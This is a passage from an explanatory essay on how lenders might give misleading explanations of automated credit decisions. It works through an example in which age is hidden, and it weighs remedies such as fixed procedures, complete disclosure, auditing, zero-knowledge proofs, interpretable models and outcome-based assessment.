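On the other hand, a misleading attribution is harder to refute. The applicant can't show that a share of zero is wrong unless she knows the method and comparison used to calculate it, and it may be correct under the comparison the lender chose. A provider willing to fabricate numbers is therefore probably safer giving attributions.

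### Do causal methods narrow the choice?

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh hope that explanations aimed at understanding will be harder to hack, because people would then be searching for the core reasons rather than for whatever suits them. They suggest that causal methods like Baron's could in principle identify these reasons. They accept that every counterfactual method, including one designed for understanding, remains open to some hacking, because people can still search in a motivated way.

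Causal methods give the provider less choice over which causes to report if they require a complete list. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, a lender that had to report every cause of the refusal would have to include the two pairs that contain age. The lender also couldn't pad the causes with irrelevant factors, because the definition excludes superfluous parts.

But someone has to decide which variables go into the causal model. The lender could argue that nobody can change a person's age, and so treat it as a fixed background fact. Only income and debt could then vary in the model, and the complete list of causes would have one entry, income and debt together. The applicant would receive the same letter as before, now backed by a causal analysis. The lender's argument wouldn't be unusual, since systems that give advice often treat age, gender and race as fixed, for good reason.

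The lender can also choose which arrows to draw in the graph. If it assumes that a higher income would have paid off the applicant's debt, it could tell her that a high enough income would have got her approved, without mentioning her debt or age. Running the model can't test that assumption, so a lender that wanted to mislead her could pick the graph with the most convenient result from several that fit the data.

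The causal approach therefore narrows the lender's choice when the question is how the model responded to its inputs, because a complete list of causes that treats every input as a variable leaves very little to select. But explaining what would have happened to the applicant also requires choosing a causal graph, and that choice is harder to check than the choice among counterfactuals.

Outsiders who investigate discrimination can't avoid the causal graph altogether. Popoola and Sheppard consider how to find out whether a person would have received a different explanation if they had belonged to another group. Real records show each person in only one group, so the investigator has to construct an altered version of the person, match them with someone similar, or know the causal graph. If the lender and the investigator use different graphs, they may disagree about what an applicant's record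 would have looked like in the other group, even if they agree about what the model would do with any given record.

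## Checking explanations, and deciding without them

The refused applicant can't tell from the lender's letter alone whether it is honest. A fabricated or mistaken letter looks just like a true one, and a selective letter leaves out some reasons but states only true ones. To protect her, someone has to restrict what the lender can write or check the letter against what the model does.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

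Because cherry-picking is hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues want to leave providers less to choose from. They recommend that a provider disclose its whole explanation procedure, including all settings, random seeds and the amount of computation. The amount matters because many search programs stop before they have tried everything, so a longer search may return a different explanation. They also want a policy to determine the seeds, such as using a set declared beforehand, so that the provider can't choose them.

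Suppose the lender must declare all this, along with its ranking and tie-breaking rules, before it sees any applications. It then can't pick an explanation to suit each applicant, and if the procedure always names particular features, it can't send empty letters either. But someone has to rerun the procedure to detect a fabricated letter. The lender can also declare a biased procedure, such as a tie-break that always puts age last, and keep age out of every letter without breaking its own rules.

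A random tie-break would make this much harder. If software chose at random among the smallest changes, the refused applicant's letter would mention age with a probability of 2/3. For an applicant with only sufficient income, or only low debt, the probability would be 1/2. If each of these three people received one letter, the chance that no letter mentioned age would be 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. With ten letters to each kind of applicant, it would be about one in 62 billion. A particular applicant might still receive a letter that didn't mention age, but the lender would almost certainly be unable to hide age from everyone.

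The lender could also try 50 procedures on last year's refusals and declare the one whose explanations include age least often. A regulator could draw the random seeds after the lender has declared everything else, but the lender would still have chosen the method. Hinns and colleagues therefore favour common standards for whole industries such as banking, covering the kinds of model, the explanation methods and the ranking rules.

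Under a fixed procedure, even an honest lender that knows a clearer explanation must send the one the procedure produces. A common standard also requires agreement on questions with no single right answer, such as whether an explanation should include changes that nobody can make.

### Disclosing every smallest change

A stricter rule would require the lender to report everything, so that it has nothing to select.

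| What the lender must disclose | What the refused applicant learns | Does age appear? |
|---|---|---|
| One smallest change | Sufficient income and low debt would have got her the loan | No |
| One sufficient reason | Insufficient income and high debt were enough for a refusal | No |
| Every smallest change | Income and debt, income and age, or debt and age would have been enough to change | Yes, in two of the three |
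| Every sufficient reason | Income and debt, income and age, or debt and age were enough for a refusal | Yes, in two of the three |

A single sufficient reason can be selective even when somebody has verified that it is neither fabricated nor mistaken. The lender could truthfully add, "With your income and debt, we would have refused you at any age," and the applicant would probably conclude that age played no part. In fact, her age would have decided the outcome if either her income or her debt had been satisfactory, which she can learn only from a complete list of sufficient reasons.

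The lender needs to provide only one of the two complete lists. To reverse the refusal, the applicant must change at least one feature in every sufficient reason, because any reason left intact would still guarantee a refusal. With yes/no features, the smallest sets of features that include at least one from every sufficient reason are exactly the smallest changes that reverse the decision, so anyone who has one list can work out the other.

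The rule must also define "smallest" carefully. Suppose a different lender approves anyone with sufficient income, and also anyone with low debt and more than ten years to retirement. An applicant who meets none of these conditions would have got the loan if her income had been sufficient, or if her debt and age had both been different. If the lender had to report only the changes with the fewest features, it would report income and leave out debt and age. It should have to report every set of changes that would lead to approval, but wouldn't if any one of them were dropped. That includes the combination of debt and age.

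Complete lists soon become too long. The lender with 21 features would have to give some applicants hundreds of thousands of reasons, and a lender with a large network may be unable to compute them all. A shorter list would include every feature that appears in at least one smallest change. The refused applicant would learn that her age mattered, but not how many changes she needed. Even this list can take too long to compute for a network.

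### Letting an auditor run the model

An auditor who can submit applications to the model can catch false counterfactuals, and she can also test directly whether age affects decisions, without relying on the lender's letters. Under the loan rule, eight runs are enough for her to see that age decides the outcome whenever exactly one of income and debt is satisfactory.

She has to vary more than age to see this. If she changed only the age in the refused applicant's record, the lender would still refuse, and she might wrongly conclude that age was irrelevant. With 20 yes/no features, there are over a million combinations to try. A practical compromise is to switch the age in a sample of real applications and count how many decisions change, but this misses cases where age mattered only in combination with other features.

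An auditor also needs to know that she is testing the model that made the decisions. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a company with a confidential model can explain its decisions with a different one, swap models for particular applicants or change the model after the audit. Customers could look for contradictions among their letters, but no single customer has enough of them, and this would leave the burden of proof entirely on customers.

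### Proving how an explanation was computed

Yadav and colleagues designed a system that lets customers check an explanation while the model stays secret. It combines two cryptographic tools. The first is a *commitment*, a short string that the lender calculates from its model's parameters and publishes. Nobody can recover the parameters from the string, and the lender can't later find different parameters that match it. The second is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result without revealing anything else about the data. A dishonest lender has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false result.

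The explanations come from LIME, which fits its weighted sum to altered copies of the application. The procedure is as follows:

1. The lender publishes commitments to its model's parameters and to a secret random number. The model's general design is public. The settings for LIME are either public or covered by a commitment.
2. The applicant sends her features and a random number of her own.
3. The lender's software generates the altered copies from the sum of the two numbers.
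4. The lender returns its decision, LIME's weights and a proof that both came from the committed model.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof.

The two random numbers keep the lender from drawing new sets of copies until the weights look harmless. The same method could settle ties among counterfactuals fairly.

Fitting the weighted sum inside a proof would be slow, so the lender proves instead that its weights are close to the best ones. Let l(w) be the quantity that LIME tries to make as small as possible, w the lender's weights and w\* the best possible weights. A related calculation gives a number g that is never larger than l(w\*). Therefore

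l(w) − l(w\*) ≤ l(w) − g.

If the right-hand side is no larger than a small tolerance, the lender's weights are within that tolerance of the best result, and checking this doesn't require computing w\*.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three sets of income and credit records, using networks with two layers of 16 units and collections of five or six decision trees. When each explanation used 300 altered copies, generating a proof for a network took at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors. Checking the proof took at most 0.12 seconds, and its size was about 13 kilobytes. The software requires rounded parameters, which lowered the networks' accuracy by about 1 per cent.

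They also tried BorderLIME, a version for cases far from the decision boundary. All the altered copies of a case like this may get the same decision, leaving no difference for LIME to explain. BorderLIME moves away from the case in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the nearest point where it changed. Its proofs took nearly five minutes.

A valid proof prevents the lender from falsely reporting weights that LIME didn't produce, or mistakenly explaining a decision with an outdated model. But it doesn't show that the weights are a good explanation. The lender could attach a valid proof to the three zeros that LIME gives the refused applicant when the copies are very close to her. It could also have tried many LIME settings before committing to the most convenient one.

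Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender can also cheat by training a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. Every proof about that model will still be valid, so preventing this requires a proof of how the lender trained it. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes one for XGBoost, a popular program that builds collections of decision trees. The lender proves that it knows a dataset from which the agreed training algorithm produces the committed model. This would stop the lender from secretly altering the algorithm to favour innocent-looking explanations, but not from choosing or altering the training records.

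Proofs for large models still take prohibitively long to produce. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that a system called zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to produce a proof for 64 tokens (pieces of words) from a language model. Generating the response itself took less than a tenth of a second on the same machine, which had 192 processor cores. A LIME explanation with 300 copies would require proving 300 such runs, which would take about 12 hours at that rate.

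Proving a counterfactual should take much less computation, because the lender only has to prove one run of the model on the altered application. Such a proof would rule out false counterfactuals, but the lender could still choose which true ones to report, since proving that one change works does not reveal which others would have worked.

### Whether the model needs to be secret

Zero-knowledge proofs are worth using only if the lender has a good reason to keep its model secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn against accepting such reasons without scrutiny. Organisations usually say that competitors would copy the model or that applicants would game it to get approvals they don't deserve. Both risks can be real, but secrecy also hides bias and careless design, so an organisation may cite these risks to protect itself.

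In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when an agent, someone who is supposed to act for others, pursues private interests instead. Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations that make important decisions about people are, to varying degrees, agents of the public, and that the public needs information to supervise them. Opacity of this kind is a choice that they would not leave to the organisation alone.

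Their proposal starts with error rates, which an organisation can publish without helping competitors or cheats. If errors fall much more heavily on one social group, or one kind of error is much more common than the other, a court or regulator would presume that the organisation must disclose more. The organisation could rebut this by justifying the pattern. It could also disclose different information to applicants, competitors and the general public.

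This argument gives the lender little reason to hide the role of age. An applicant who learns that income counts might exaggerate hers, but she can't change her age. The lender has a better case for keeping its exact rule from competitors, but it could tell applicants which features it uses without revealing how it combines them.

Error rates are hard to measure in lending, however. A lender finds out which of its borrowers default, but not which of the people it refused would have repaid. To learn that, it would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse, and accept the losses. The missing figure matters because a lender that mainly wants to avoid defaults may care too little about wrongful refusals.

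Cofone and Strandburg also think that people often overstate technical opacity, since an organisation can disclose a lot, such as what data a model learned from and how its designers set it up, even when the model is very complex. These disclosures help people judge the model, but they don't explain why the lender refused the adult, since the specialist already has all the files and still can't say what led to the decision. To make that refusal explainable, the lender might have to use a different model.

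### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* makes the best-known case that organisations should use models people can understand directly for important decisions. She argues that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself.

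Rudin denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. She says that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as income or age. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts re-arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County in Florida. Predictive multiplicity also supports her view, because if many different models are equally accurate, one of them may well be simple.

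*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) favours interpretable models where available, but cautions that an equally accurate simple model can be hard to find and may not exist. Lending is one of the more promising areas for interpretable models. Hinns and colleagues note that retail banks have long used simple linear scorecards, although no law requires it.

One successful example doesn't show how much accuracy lenders would generally lose with a simpler model, so a lender should compare a simple and a complex model on many of its own records. With 1,000 test cases, a measured accuracy of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a small loss could go unnoticed. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, losing even one percentage point would mean 1,000 more wrong decisions.

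Simple models are harder to find for images and text. Babic and colleagues suggest that a simple model is more likely to work when a few quantities can capture the relevant information in the data. For a loan application, somebody has already chosen those quantities. An X-ray consists of pixels that mean little individually, so a short rule about them would not help anyone even if it were accurate.

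An interpretable model removes model opacity, but it removes outcome opacity only if each decision also has a short explanation. In Rudin's example, the condition that applies to a person is a short explanation of the prediction. The film-review classifier's decision has no short explanation when a review contains 400 recognised words, even though the specialist can look up every weight. A lender that wants to explain each decision should therefore limit how many features can affect it, not just choose a linear model.

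Interpretable models don't prevent misleading letters either. The lender that never mentioned age used a rule anyone could understand in a minute, but its letters could mislead the applicant because it kept the rule secret. If it published the rule, she could check her letter against it and would need no other explanation.

### Trusting a decision because someone can justify it

Babic and colleagues argue instead that we can trust a model that people can't read, even without an explanation, if it is reliable and people can justify its decisions. They distinguish *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John gives blood because he wants the blood service to test him for a contagious disease. This explains his donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without any risk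 to patients. Methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to give something like motivating reasons, but Babic and colleagues argue that they fail to do so. People can give normative reasons for a decision without knowing how the model reached it.

People already trust many things they don't understand. Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades, although nobody fully knows how it relieves pain. People trust such drugs because of clinical trials and because they trust the institutions that approve them. Similarly, an American appeals court normally asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what privately moved the judge.

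Suppose an algorithm places a patient low on the waiting list for a kidney. People justifying this would consider how much he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would give him. They might also insist that his race must not count. Babic and colleagues would leave this moral reasoning to people rather than software, and let them examine the results, the process or both.

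A justification can sometimes reveal what an explanation leaves out. Suppose the lender refuses a woman close to retirement who has sufficient income and high debt, and gives her debt as the justification. It also approves people with the same income and debt who are further from retirement. If she or an auditor finds out, the lender must either admit that it treats similar people differently or defend its use of age. This check requires access to the lender's other decisions.

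Another of their examples raises a difficulty for this view. They imagine a transparent system for allocating organs that is fair except that it reduces the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. They use the example to show that understanding a system does not always make people trust it. But if a patient who loses her place because of her car is also old and frail, the hospital can give sound medical reasons for ranking her low. Those reasons may all be true, and she will never learn that her car was the cause.

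Babic and colleagues could reply that a process that penalises red cars is itself unjustifiable. That is right, but somebody has to discover the penalty before objecting to it. Babic and colleagues also accept that evidence that a judge was bribed would matter on appeal. So the actual cause of a decision matters at least when it might have been improper, and many people who ask for explanations suspect that it was.

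### Judging systems by their outcomes

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, proposes that we judge automated systems mainly by the effects of their decisions. She begins with why people want explanations. A rejected mortgage applicant usually needs to know which factor made the difference, in enough detail to act on it. It helps her to hear that she lacks a long loan history, but not that the bank considered her a risk. If she suspects unfairness, she also needs to know why the bank counts loan history, since it might be a sign of responsible borrowing or might merely correlate with wealth.

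Taylor doubts that complex systems can reliably provide the factor that made the difference, or that it even makes sense to ask a machine for its reasons. She thinks that if a system consistently favours the rich or promotes racist policies, that is enough to object to it, without finding out how it does so.

Her first doubt seems too strong, because anyone who can run a model can often find a change that would have reversed its decision. Her second doubt is more convincing, although the lender's staff can still say why they gave the model a particular feature.

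Outcomes are useful for detecting unfairness to groups. If the eight possible kinds of applicant are equally common, the three-feature rule approves 75 per cent of those far from retirement and 25 per cent of those close to it. An auditor would notice that gap without reading any explanations, but she could not tell from it whether age contributed to one person's refusal. For example, an applicant with insufficient income and high debt is refused at any age.

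Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individuals. Approval rates would not help the applicant whose income a clerk recorded wrongly, because one mistake among 10,000 applications has almost no effect on them. The lender can also justify refusing her, because insufficient income is a respectable reason. To correct the mistake, she has to learn that the lender refused her because its model received a 0 for her income.
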